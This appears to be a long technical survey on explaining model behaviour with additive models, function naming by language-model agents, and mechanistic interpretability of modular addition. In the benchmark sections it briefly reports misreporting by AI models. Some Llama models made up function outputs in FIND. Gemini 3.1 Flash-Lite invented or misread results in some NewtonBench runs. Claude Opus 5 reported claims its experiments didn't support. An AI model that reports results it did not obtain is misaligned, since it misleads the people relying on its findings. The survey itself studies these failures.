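Within an interval, x1 is nearly constant, so the local effects can vary only if another input changes the effect of x1. For the model x1³ + x2 + 0.5·x1·x2, the local effect of x1 is 3·x1² + 0.5·x2. In any one interval, the GAM's constant accounts for the first term, and its curve for x2 has a slope of 0.5, which describes the interaction.

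The method tests whether each curve is flat and combines the results across intervals to decide which inputs interact with x1. Heiß and colleagues treat the resulting p-values as a rough guide, because the tests assume random noise and a model's outputs have none. They then sort the interactions into three types by comparing the curves from different intervals:

| Type | Example | Curves in different intervals of x1 |
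|---|---|---|
| Linear in x1 | x1·exp(x3) | Identical |
| Product-separable | x1²·x4 | Same shape, different scale |
| Other | sin(π·x1·x6) | Different shapes |

The test for a linear interaction fits a single curve to the results from all the intervals and requires an R² of at least 0.9. The test for a product-separable interaction first divides each interval's curve by its value at a reference point to remove the differences in scale. "Linear" refers only to the factor of interest, so x1²·x4 is product-separable if that factor is x1 and linear if it is x4.

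For the first two types, the result is one curve. In the first example, the curve would be an exponential in x3, up to a constant, so library matching could identify it. For other interactions, SAILS adds up the curves from left to right across the intervals and plots one line for each interval of x1. This works for any pairwise interaction, but the reader has to compare many lines.

#### The simulations

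Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on a formula with nine inputs between −1 and 1, the last three of which had no effect:

3·x1 + x2 + … + x6 + x1·x2 + x1·exp(x3) + x1²·x4 + x1²·log(|x5| + 1) + sin(π·x1·x6)

They drew 1,000 cases in each of 30 repetitions and queried the formula itself, so errors in a trained model couldn't affect the main results. The table shows how the method did in four settings.

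| Setting | Finding interactions | Recognising linear ones | Recognising product-separable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | Very few errors | Perfect | Perfect |
| Correlations up to about 0.85 with x1 | Still reliable | Perfect, but with lower scores | Fails for the more correlated inputs |
| Independent, with x1·x2·x3 added | Still reliable | Little change | Much worse |
| Also with cos(π·x1·x2·x4) and x1²·x5·x6² | Slightly more errors | Scores fall | Much worse |

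Correlation complicates the test because a GAM centres its curves. If x4 tends to rise with x1, the average of x4 differs between intervals, so the GAM shifts each curve by a different amount. The curves for x1²·x4 are then no longer multiples of each other. At a correlation of 0.85, no value of x4 occurred in all the intervals, so the curves had no common reference point and the test was impossible.

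When the formula includes an interaction among three inputs, such as x1·x2·x3, the local effects include products such as x2·x3, which a GAM of the local effects can't represent. The misfit distorted the curves enough to spoil the test for product-separable interactions, even for inputs outside that term. In the most complex setting, the plots mixed the pairwise and higher-order effects.

SAILS often failed to recognise a linear or product-separable interaction but rarely reported one that wasn't there, so a positive result is more informative than a negative one.

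#### Electricity use in Tetouan

The real-data test used a boosted-tree model that predicted hourly electricity use in one zone of Tetouan, Morocco, from weather and time. The model had an R² of 0.92 on data from about the last two months of 2017, which were not used in training. Heiß and colleagues chose total solar radiation as the factor of interest. The GAMs of its local effects had an average R² of 0.96 on the cases used to fit them.

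All six other inputs interacted with radiation, but none of the interactions qualified as linear or product-separable. Wind speed came closest, with a score of 0.889 for product-separability. The inputs are far from independent, since high radiation occurs only during the day. The simulations suggest that the test can fail to detect a simple form when inputs are dependent, so these results don't show that the model's interactions are complicated.

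The general plots still showed interpretable patterns. Daytime consumption was higher when radiation was low, which the researchers attribute to lighting in overcast weather. Consumption was also higher when radiation and temperature were both low, or both high, which fits demand for heating and cooling. These explanations are plausible but untested.

SAILS also relies on an unproved conjecture that its curves approximate the derivatives of the pairwise interactions. The simulations support this for independent inputs.

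### Models that go beyond pairs

Other classes of model can represent interactions among any number of inputs while still using one-variable functions. The table shows how four of them could express x1·x2 exactly for inputs between −1 and 1.

| Class | A way to express x1·x2 |
|---|---|
| Shape arithmetic expression | x1·x2 |
| Separable products with positive factors | Four products of two curves, two added and two subtracted |
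| Neural additive experts | Two lines for x1, mixed in proportions that depend on x2 |
| Projected additive model | (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4 |

#### Shape arithmetic expressions

Shape arithmetic expressions combine learned curves using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. To show why GAMs need extending, *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* compares the R² of GAMs, GAMs with pair terms, and the boosted-tree program XGBoost on noise-free data from physics formulas.

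| Formula | GAM | With pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two points in a plane | 0.229 | 0.966 | 0.989 |
| Torque, r·F·sin θ | 0.760 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| Heat flow | 0.615 | 0.937 | 0.990 |
| Power radiated by a charge | 0.444 | 0.835 | 0.988 |

The distance formula is

d = √((x2 − x1)² + (y2 − y1)²)

A GAM fails because the effect of moving one point to the right depends on where the other point is. As with the product, though, whether it fails depends on the choice of factors and link. If the factors are the horizontal and vertical gaps between the points, and the link squares the distance, a GAM represents the formula exactly with two square functions.

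A search over shape arithmetic expressions can find such combinations automatically. To keep the result readable, each input may appear only once, and no curve may feed directly into another. Of 100 physics equations in a standard collection, 86 can be written within these rules. For torque, the search returned r·F·s(θ), where the curve s closely matched a sine.

A second example predicts the temperature of m grams of ice or water, starting at temperature t0, after heating with E calories. A GAM had an R² of 0.758, pair terms raised it to 0.875, and symbolic regression reached 0.867 with a formula of 40 symbols. The expression

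s1(E/m + s2(t0))

reached 0.999. The curve s2 was nearly a straight line, and s1 had flat stretches where ice melts and water boils. Their widths gave 78.85 calories per gram for melting and 540.91 for boiling, close to the true values of 79.72 and 540. No short formula describes s1 well, so a plot is the better explanation here.

The main drawback is that the reader has to work outwards from the inner curves, and the horizontal axis of s1 is a mixture of three inputs. Fitting is also slow because the program trains new curves for each formula it tries.

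#### Separable products

Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, fit a sum of stages, each the difference between two products of positive one-variable functions. Within a single product, the partial-dependence curve for a factor has the same shape as that factor's function, because averaging over the other inputs only multiplies the function by a constant. One-variable plots and a single scaling constant are therefore enough to recover each product.

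The paper's example is the product x1²·x2·(1 + x3), where the inputs are independent and x3 averages −1. Because 1 + x3 averages zero, the product's positive and negative values cancel in the average, and the ordinary partial-dependence curve for x1 is flat. Plotting the positive and negative values separately revealed the quadratic effect of x1.

The drawback is the number of curves. With eight inputs, a two-stage model has 32 curves and a ten-stage model has 160, many of which may partly cancel each other out. On California Housing, the second stage mainly corrected a mistake in the first, which had predicted high prices in the desert because the desert shares its longitude with one expensive city and its latitude with another. As with a GAM's curves, the factors may not be unique if the data cover only some combinations of inputs. Repeated fits of one stage converged to two different versions.

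The method was the most accurate interpretable model on five of 27 datasets. The explainable boosting machine was also best on five, and an older separable model using smooth functions was best on 13.

#### Neural additive experts

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, give each input several small networks, or experts, and let the other inputs determine how to weight them. In one test, the outcome was

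x1 − 1/2 ± sin(4πx1)

plus noise, and a second input set the sign. A neural additive model learned an almost straight line for x1 because the two sines cancelled on average. The experts recovered both oscillating curves.

On California Housing, the method had an error of 0.451, compared with 0.572 for a neural additive model, 0.476 for the best model with pair terms and 0.443 for XGBoost. The user can move the model gradually towards an ordinary GAM by penalising differences between experts.

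Each input still has only one plot, but it shows a band instead of a curve. At each input value, the band runs from the lowest expert's output to the highest. The plot shows how much the effect of x1 might vary, but not what determines where the effect falls within the band. The edges can also suggest the wrong function family. If two experts learned the curves above exactly, the upper edge would be x1 − 1/2 + |sin(4πx1)|, which is a rising series of humps instead of a sine.

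#### Projected additive models

Projected additive models fit their curves to weighted sums of the inputs. *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators* (Phan, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) proves that these models can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, given enough weighted sums. The number needed can be very large. For functions of ten inputs with two continuous derivatives, the paper's worst-case rate implies that halving the error takes about 23 times as many weighted sums.

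This class suits problems in which a few combinations of inputs matter, especially if the combinations are meaningful, such as the difference between two positions. Otherwise the curves may be easy to name but provide little information about any one input. For example, a projected model of x1·x2 contains two squares, although neither input has a quadratic effect. Phan and colleagues use the weights to rank the inputs and remove unnecessary ones, and they can replace the learned curves with formulas. They don't expect the result to be the exact law behind the data, partly because additive models need many terms to approximate division, and they recommend dedicated symbolic regression for finding that law.

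## Can language models name a function by querying it?

Language models can often name a simple function by querying it, as long as there is no noise. They do much worse when the formula is unfamiliar or part of a larger system. They may still produce a formula that predicts the outputs well, but it often has the wrong form.

### Querying instead of fitting

The language model works as an agent that chooses an input, sees the output, and repeats this until it proposes a function in words or code. In the running example, f = sin(2πx1) + x2² + √x3, an agent could set x1 and x2 to 0, which makes their terms vanish, and query x3 at 0.04, 0.25 and 1. The three outputs, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, suggest a square root. Fitting a GAM and then naming its curves usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries. The agent also isn't limited to a library of functions, since it can propose any function from its training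 data.

Fitting a curve first is safer if the name is wrong, because the analyst still has the curve and can measure how far the named function departs from it. An agent's answer may rest on only a few points. The three queries above also can't reveal an interaction such as x1·x3, because adding it to f would change none of the three outputs. A GAM fitted to the new model would have an R² below 1.

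### The FIND benchmark

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 1,000 hidden functions of one number, including sines, square roots and reciprocals. Some functions had added noise, some returned random values on part of their range, and some were small neural networks trained to imitate a function. The language model could query each function at values between −128 and 128, then had to describe it in words and write code that reproduced it.

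The code counted as a success if its normalised squared error over that range was below 0.1:

E[(f − g)²] / E[f²] < 0.1

where f is the hidden function and g is the agent's code. GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the functions, GPT-3.5 on 12%, and the larger of two Llama 2 models on 1%. The Llama models often made up outputs instead of running the function. All of these models are now several generations old.

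The criterion scores only an answer's predictions, so an answer can name the wrong function family and still pass, or name the right one and fail. The table gives three invented examples.

| Hidden function | Answer | Right family? | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 96 times the absolute value of x | No | 0.06 | Pass |
| 10 + sin x | 10 | No | 0.005 | Pass |
| sin x | sin(1.005x) | Yes | 0.13 | Fail |

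The sine fails because the range covers about 41 cycles, so a tiny error in the frequency puts the two waves out of phase. The constant passes because the error is divided by the average square of f, and a large offset increases that average. FIND gives its functions random scales and offsets between −30 and 30. If all values are equally likely, a constant would pass the test for nearly a quarter of the sines.

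One published GPT-4 transcript shows the same problem. The hidden function was a hyperbolic tangent that drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50, and the output fell from 8.05 at x = 5 to 1.23 at x = 7. But its code put the drop between −6 and 0 and made it quadratic. This answer still passes, with an error of about 0.04 on evenly spaced test points, because the function is almost constant on either side of the drop. The share of functions that GPT-4 named correctly could therefore be higher or lower than 33%.

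### Scoring the form

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) scores the form of an answer separately from its predictions. Each of its 324 tasks, drawn from 12 areas of physics, hides an altered version of a known law, so that a model can't succeed by recalling the original. An altered law of gravity might use the distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The score for form, symbolic accuracy, is the share of answers mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, ignoring the values of physical constants. This is close to scoring whether the answer belongs to the right function family. A language model judges equivalence, and it agreed with human experts in 98.3% of cases.

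The agent knows in advance which variables matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, so the tasks mainly test whether it can find the form of the law. In the simplest tasks, a query returns the law's output directly. The other tasks are harder and test more than naming, because the law is one part of a simulated system and the agent also has to work out how the system's outputs depend on it.

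Of the 11 models in the original study, GPT-5 had the highest symbolic accuracy, at 72.9%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.0%. In the hardest setting they scored 29.9% and 13.9%, and every other model scored below 5%.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for three newer models. It compares a plain loop of reasoning and querying with EpiCompass, a program that records the evidence for and against each hypothesis, rechecks the hypotheses after every experiment, and makes the model review the whole record before submitting an answer. The table shows symbolic accuracy in percent. Every column except the last is for the plain loop.

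| Model | Direct output, easy | Direct output, hard | Complex system, hard | All tasks | All tasks, EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1 | 44.4 | 3.7 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 | 37.7 | 53.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4 | 56.9 | 12.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |

The easy tasks with direct output most resemble naming a function, and all three models did well on them. Many of the failures on other tasks came from how the models handled evidence. In 25.1% of 243 runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model made claims that its own data didn't support, for example by misreading or inventing a result. In 15.7%, it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. EpiCompass reduced these rates to 19.8% and 9.5%.

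### Results for GPT-6 and its rivals

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. For each of 118 problems from current research, they changed the structure of a published formula and fitted the constants to real data. For example, they might add a term to a law of ground motion in earthquakes. The models could make a limited number of queries to a simulator that ran the new formula with realistic noise.

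GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden structure in 42% of the problems, the most of any model, while GPT-4o-mini recovered it in none. The models had at most 30 turns, and those with adjustable reasoning effort ran at the medium setting, so GPT-6 might do better with more turns or higher reasoning effort.

To test how much memory helped, the team asked models to write down each published formula from a description of the variables alone. All 14 models succeeded on 11 of the problems, and none succeeded on 46. Agents recovered at least the published part of the formula 92% of the time on the 11 familiar problems, compared with 61% on the 46 unfamiliar ones. They recovered the full formula 12–13% of the time on average in both groups, so memory helped with the published part but apparently not with the new one. In a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, every model found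 the published form but none found the full formula. GPT-6's success doesn't seem to depend on recall, because it recovered 39% of the unfamiliar laws.

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing between formulas with finding one unaided. It used 20 classic laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, each in its original form and an altered one. In one kind of task, the agent saw both formulas and had to decide which one the simulator used. This task is like matching a curve to a library of two functions, one of which is certain to be right. GPT-6 Astra gave accurate predictions for over 95% of the recent relations after a single query.

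Without the candidates, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula for 16.7% of the altered recent relations. No model exceeded 1.7% on the altered classic laws when it chose its own queries. The scoring is stricter than NewtonBench's because the whole expression has to match.

Given four preset observations, the nine models recovered the exact formula for an average of 58.6% of the classic laws in their original form but none of the altered ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge keeps models from recovering the altered laws. This probably explains part of the gap, but the alterations also add nonlinear terms and interactions, and four observations may be too few to identify them.

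### Good predictions with the wrong form

When Zheng and colleagues added noise to the outputs in NewtonBench, GPT-5-mini's symbolic accuracy dropped by 13–15% at a noise level of 0.0001. It kept falling as the noise rose to 0.1, while the prediction error stayed fairly stable. This fits the earlier finding that function families differ only slightly over a limited range.

Better methods can also improve predictions more than names. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, ran 576 trials on NewtonBench's direct-output tasks, without noise, using the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Their planner works in three stages:

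1. A program varies one input at a time and estimates how strongly the output responds to each.
2. The language model proposes up to five formulas, and the program chooses further queries, a few at a time.
3. A fresh prompt gives the model the observations and any draft answer, and it writes the final formula.

The table compares the planner with an agent that chose its own queries, on tasks of medium difficulty. Both could run code. The error is based on the logarithms of the outputs, and lower is better.

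| Model | Method | Queries | Prediction error | Symbolic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Own queries | 22.5 | 2.514 | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Planner | 8.6 | 0.202 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own queries | 43.0 | 0.626 | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Planner | 8.9 | 0.149 | 43.1% |

For GPT-4.1, the planner cut the error by three-quarters but raised symbolic accuracy by only 5.6 percentage points. Symbolic accuracy rose in two of the twelve areas of physics and did not change in the other ten. Neither model ever recovered the altered versions of Malus's law or the Bose–Einstein distribution, whose textbook forms contain a cosine and an exponential. The program's automatic analysis fits products of powers, so it would help less with functions like these.

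Mandve and Fernando also found flaws in the benchmark's error measure. It ignores the sign of the output, so a function and its negative get the same score. It also skips inputs where the submitted formula gives no valid number. One submission made predictions at only 770 of 4,259 points and still received an ordinary-looking score. The planner kept its advantage when Mandve and Fernando required a prediction at every point.

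In SciGame, 48% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs failed because the model did not recover the exact equation. Zhao and colleagues report that strong models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a physically motivated formula. Polynomials are another family that can approximate others over a limited range.

Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 across problems between how well GPT-6 fitted real data and how much of the hidden formula it recovered in the matching simulator. The two tasks involve different formulas and data, but the result still suggests that measuring fit is no substitute for checking the form.

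### Choosing what to query

An agent can only name a function from what its queries reveal, and models don't always choose good queries. On SciGame's altered recent relations, GPT-6 Astra predicted accurately in 65.3% of runs when it received eight preset observations. When it chose its own inputs, it succeeded within eight steps in only 30.6% of runs. Choosing its own inputs helped when it could take more steps. Weaker models such as GPT-5.6 Terra did worse with their own queries than with four preset ones, even without a fixed limit.

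The previous sections recommended querying a model where the candidate formulas disagree most. Mandve and Fernando tested two versions of this rule against random choice. With GPT-4.1 and access to code, random queries led to the right form in 11 of 24 trials and each disagreement rule in 10, but the disagreement rules gave lower prediction errors. This is weak evidence against the rule, because there were so few trials and every version used the same initial probes. The rule may also help less when a language model proposes the candidates, because they can all be wrong, in which case the points where they disagree need not be informative.

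In NewtonBench, access to code helped weaker models, which struggled with arithmetic, but slightly lowered the scores of stronger ones. GPT-5-mini used code mainly to fit functions. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the stronger models settled too early on a formula that fitted well enough, though their evidence is correlational.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, placed 12 models in simulated rooms without giving them a task. The models could move objects and build tools, and 14 of the rooms each had one altered law of physics. To succeed, a model had to state the law correctly and support it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never succeeded. Claude Opus 5 also stated the law correctly in 16.7% of runs, but its reports always contained claims that its experiments didn't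 support.

These scores are weak evidence of how well models can name functions. In one room, for example, a force pushes a red ball north but stops for ten counts after any push or throw. Discovering this takes attention and careful experiments, but no knowledge of function families. When GPT-6 Astra was told to look for an altered law and given a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%, so part of the difficulty was knowing what to investigate.

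### Checking a verbal explanation

A language model can give a good explanation of a relation in words but a bad formula for it. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own queries on SciGame's altered recent relations, its explanations scored 0.815 out of 1, but it found the exact formula in only 1.4% of runs and its predictions scored 0.060 out of 1.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, propose an automatic check for descriptions of a known formula. The language model makes no queries here. A symbolic regression program first fits a formula to data, and then:

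1. One copy of Llama 3 8B describes the formula in words.
2. Another copy tries to rebuild the formula from the description.
3. A program compares the two formulas at 200 inputs. The description passes if their outputs never differ by more than 2% of the standard deviation of the outcome.
4. If it fails, the first copy writes a more detailed description, up to a limit of five levels.

Of 250 runs on five datasets, 84% ended with a description that passed. The pass rate was 90% on a dataset generated from trigonometric functions, even though the formulas fitted the data badly, with an R² of 0.12 to 0.30.

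A faithful description can mislead even when the formula fits well. On another dataset, the formula x1·x2 had an R² of 0.997 and every description of it passed. The data actually came from

√(x0² + (x1·x2 − 1/(x1·x3))²)

so a reader would have received an accurate account of the wrong function. If a formula is meant to explain a trained model, one therefore has to compare the words with the formula and the formula with the model's outputs.

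Descriptions may also pass the check by restating the formula. Most of the successful descriptions came from the second level of detail, where they were supposed to give only each term and the direction of its effect. Direction alone isn't enough to determine a coefficient to within 2%, so many of these descriptions must also have included the numbers. Mayrhuber and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the descriptions useful.

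### Language models as readers of GAM curves

A language model can read curves that a GAM has already learned instead of querying the function itself. In 2023, Benjamin Lengerich, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues converted the curves of fitted GAMs into text and gave them to a language model one at a time, so the whole GAM didn't have to fit into one prompt. The language model could summarise the curves, point out features that contradicted medical knowledge, and suggest repairs. These were demonstrations on health-care examples, so they don't measure how often a language model would choose the right function family.

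Background knowledge can help a language model spot a suspicious curve, but it could also bias the name the model gives it. For example, a model whose background knowledge suggests that risk rises exponentially with age may call a curve exponential when a square fits better. The SciGame results on altered laws make this a realistic concern. Removing the axis labels when asking for a name, and restoring them when asking whether the curve makes sense, could guard against this bias.

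It isn't yet clear whether an agent names functions better than a GAM followed by library matching. NewtonBench compared only language models, leaving out traditional symbolic regression because that method can't handle laws embedded in a larger system. Huang and colleagues also compared only language models.

The two approaches could work together. A language model could look at a fitted curve and suggest functions missing from the library, such as the Bessel function in MorphingNet's case. Ordinary numerical fitting would then determine the best candidate, so a persuasive description couldn't make up for a poor fit.

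## What does a correctly named function leave unexplained?

Naming a function correctly does not explain how the model computes it or show whether the relationship holds in the world. Small networks that add numbers are a good example of the first gap because researchers have reverse-engineered them in detail. The best-known example of the second is a pneumonia model in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death.

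### One function, several computations

A program can compute x1·x2 by multiplying or by working out ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4. Both methods give the same output for every input, so no query can show which one the program uses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A surrogate's fidelity measures only behavioural faithfulness, so a GAM with an R² of 1 may work nothing like the network it describes. The difference between the two kinds of faithfulness is much smaller when the GAM itself makes the predictions.

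### Sines and cosines in modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too. For inputs a and b, the network scores each candidate answer c and picks the one with the highest score.

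A sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in these scores:

Σ αk·cos(wk(a + b − c)), where wk = 2πk/113

Here k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, and the αk are fitted constants. Every cosine equals 1 for the correct c, but for any other c the cosines take different values and partly cancel.

That formula describes the outputs. Nanda and colleagues also proposed an account of how the network produces them:

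1. It represents a by cos(wk·a) and sin(wk·a), and b in the same way.
2. It combines these using cos(wk(a + b)) = cos(wk·a)·cos(wk·b) − sin(wk·a)·sin(wk·b), and a similar identity for the sine.
3. It combines the results with cos(wk·c) and sin(wk·c) to get the cosines in the formula, and adds them up.

The evidence for this account comes from inside the network. Its representations of the input numbers contained only six sizeable frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five. The final step uses the neurons' activity along ten directions, two per frequency. The sine or cosine of wk(a + b) explained 93–98% of the variance in activity along each direction. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%.

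The 95% fit to the scores could not have established this, because a network that memorised a suitable table of scores would fit the formula just as well.

Similar computations appear in other kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model trained on pictures of numbers also learned periodic features and combined them using trigonometric identities.

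### Simple only in the right factor

A GAM with a and b as its factors would capture none of the formula. If we fix a and c and average cos(wk(a + b − c)) over all 113 values of b, the result is zero because the angles are evenly spaced around the circle. The main effect of a is therefore flat, and so is that of b, which makes the closest GAM a constant with an R² of 0.

A GAM can represent the same formula exactly if its only factor is a + b. A projected additive model could in principle find this sum itself, but otherwise the analyst has to think of it.

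The right factor can be much less obvious. Earlier work on modular multiplication had suggested that networks needed every frequency, which made their method look complicated. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if we replace each number with its discrete logarithm, the exponent that produces it from a fixed base. For example, modulo 7 with base 3, the number 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which equals 1. Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents, so the network only has to do modular addition.

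### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks with periodic representations can solve modular addition in different ways. They compared two designs on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, whose attention lets it multiply quantities that depend on the inputs. The other had constant attention, which makes such multiplication harder.

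Both networks arrange the numbers around circles. The method Nanda and colleagues described adds the angles of a and b, like turning a clock hand, so Zhong and colleagues call it the Clock. In their alternative, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Instead of multiplication, this requires absolute values, which the network's ordinary layers can compute easily.

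The Pizza works poorly when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

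The complete networks gave the same answers but different scores. For one circle with frequency w, the two methods predict these scores:

| Method | Score for candidate c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\|·cos(w(a + b − c)) |

When only one circle was left in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. A functional explanation of the scores can therefore give a clue about the algorithm that an explanation of the final answers would miss. It still doesn't determine every step of the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues derived one simple way to compute the Pizza scores, but the trained network used a more complicated version.

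Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They downloaded the two original networks and grouped the neurons by frequency. In each network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in the input to a group of neurons. The points filled a disc, as midpoints would, whereas the Clock should put them on a circle. They also trained 703 networks of each of several designs and found that the two kinds of transformer had very similar neurons. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

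This is strong evidence that the early steps are alike. The argument relies on a finding from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is roughly a cosine in a plus a cosine in b. But Zhong and colleagues had also measured a large difference in how much the two networks' scores depended on a − b, so the later steps may still differ. Everyone in the dispute agrees that these networks use periodic functions of the inputs, and the disagreement is about how the networks combine them. (Not all networks use circles, though. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks did.)

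### How language models add

The sum a + b is a straight line in each input, so a GAM can represent it exactly, but the function does not show how a model computes the sum. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add whole numbers below 100. The models represented each number as a point on a helix, using a straight line and sines and cosines with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

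Researchers tested whether the model GPT-J uses the helix by giving it an addition problem and replacing its internal representation of the first number with one from another problem. They then measured how much the score for the other problem's answer rose. It rose by 8.34 with the other problem's original representation, by 7.21 with a fitted nine-term helix, and by only 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial.

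Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use the Clock method to turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They identified the layers involved but could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it either. The evidence that the models represent numbers as helices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add them with the Clock method.

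Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a case in which someone who knows the function could easily guess the wrong computation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same three models, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The correct function is addition modulo 12. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps around a circle, as one might guess from the function and from the model's representation of months as points around a circle.

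Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from a months question into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. In one layer, 28 neurons did most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Disabling them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

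Knowing the computation also helped explain the model's mistakes. When the model got questions about months wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the correct sum (here 30) was present in 63% of tests. In those cases, the error came from converting the sum to a month. A functional explanation could have recorded which questions the model got wrong, but not which step failed. The study covers a single model and does not explain how the conversion works.

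### Asthma and pneumonia

The second gap, between the model and the world, remains even if we understand every step of the computation. Computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The team trained a neural network and a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

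Doctors on the project thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, explains that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner and that hospitals treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment lowered their risk below that of other patients. He adds that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so using it to decide whom to admit could have harmed people with asthma.

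An invented example shows how the sign of an effect can reverse. Without intensive care, pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of the others. Intensive care cuts the risk by three-quarters, and all the patients with asthma receive it but nobody else does. The death rate in the data is then 5% with asthma and 10% without. In a GAM that adds up log-odds, asthma would lower the total by 0.75. If nobody received intensive care, asthma would raise the total by 0.81.

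The value of −0.75 is correct for an insurer estimating how many patients will die under current care. A doctor deciding who needs intensive care should not use it, because that decision changes the treatment that made the value negative. In a talk, Caruana (2022) similarly describes a pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

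In the invented data, adding treatment as another input wouldn't help. Asthma and intensive care coincide in every row, which is an extreme case of concurvity, so the model can't separate their effects. Separating them would require data on patients with asthma who didn't get intensive care, which Caruana notes would be unethical to collect.

Human decisions can also affect the shape of a curve. Caruana advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which he says almost always come from human, social or policy effects. The drops in risk that Chang and colleagues found near certain blood-pressure values may be an example.

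### What separates an estimated curve from the true one

Even without a problem like the asthma one, an estimated curve can differ from the true relationship. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, divide the error of partial dependence and ALE into four parts:

| Error | Where it comes from | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | This kind of model gets the relationship wrong on average, whatever sample it learns from | A more suitable kind of model |
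| Model variance | Another training sample would give a different model | More data, or averaging several models |
| Estimation bias | The method gets the model's curve wrong on average, for instance because ALE's intervals are too wide or empty | Narrower intervals with enough cases in each |
| Estimation variance | The method averages over a limited number of cases | More cases |

The variance of a partial dependence estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases. If the factor has no interactions in the model, the variance of the centred curve is zero. ALE needs more cases because it averages separately within each interval.

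Heiß and colleagues measured these errors on simulated data. One of their formulas was

x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2

where the inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. They fitted several kinds of model to 30 samples, keeping a fifth of each sample for computing the curves. The table gives the results for x1 with well-tuned boosted trees. The two methods have different targets. Applied to the true formula, partial dependence gives the straight line x1, while ALE gives x1 + 0.45·x1², apart from constants.

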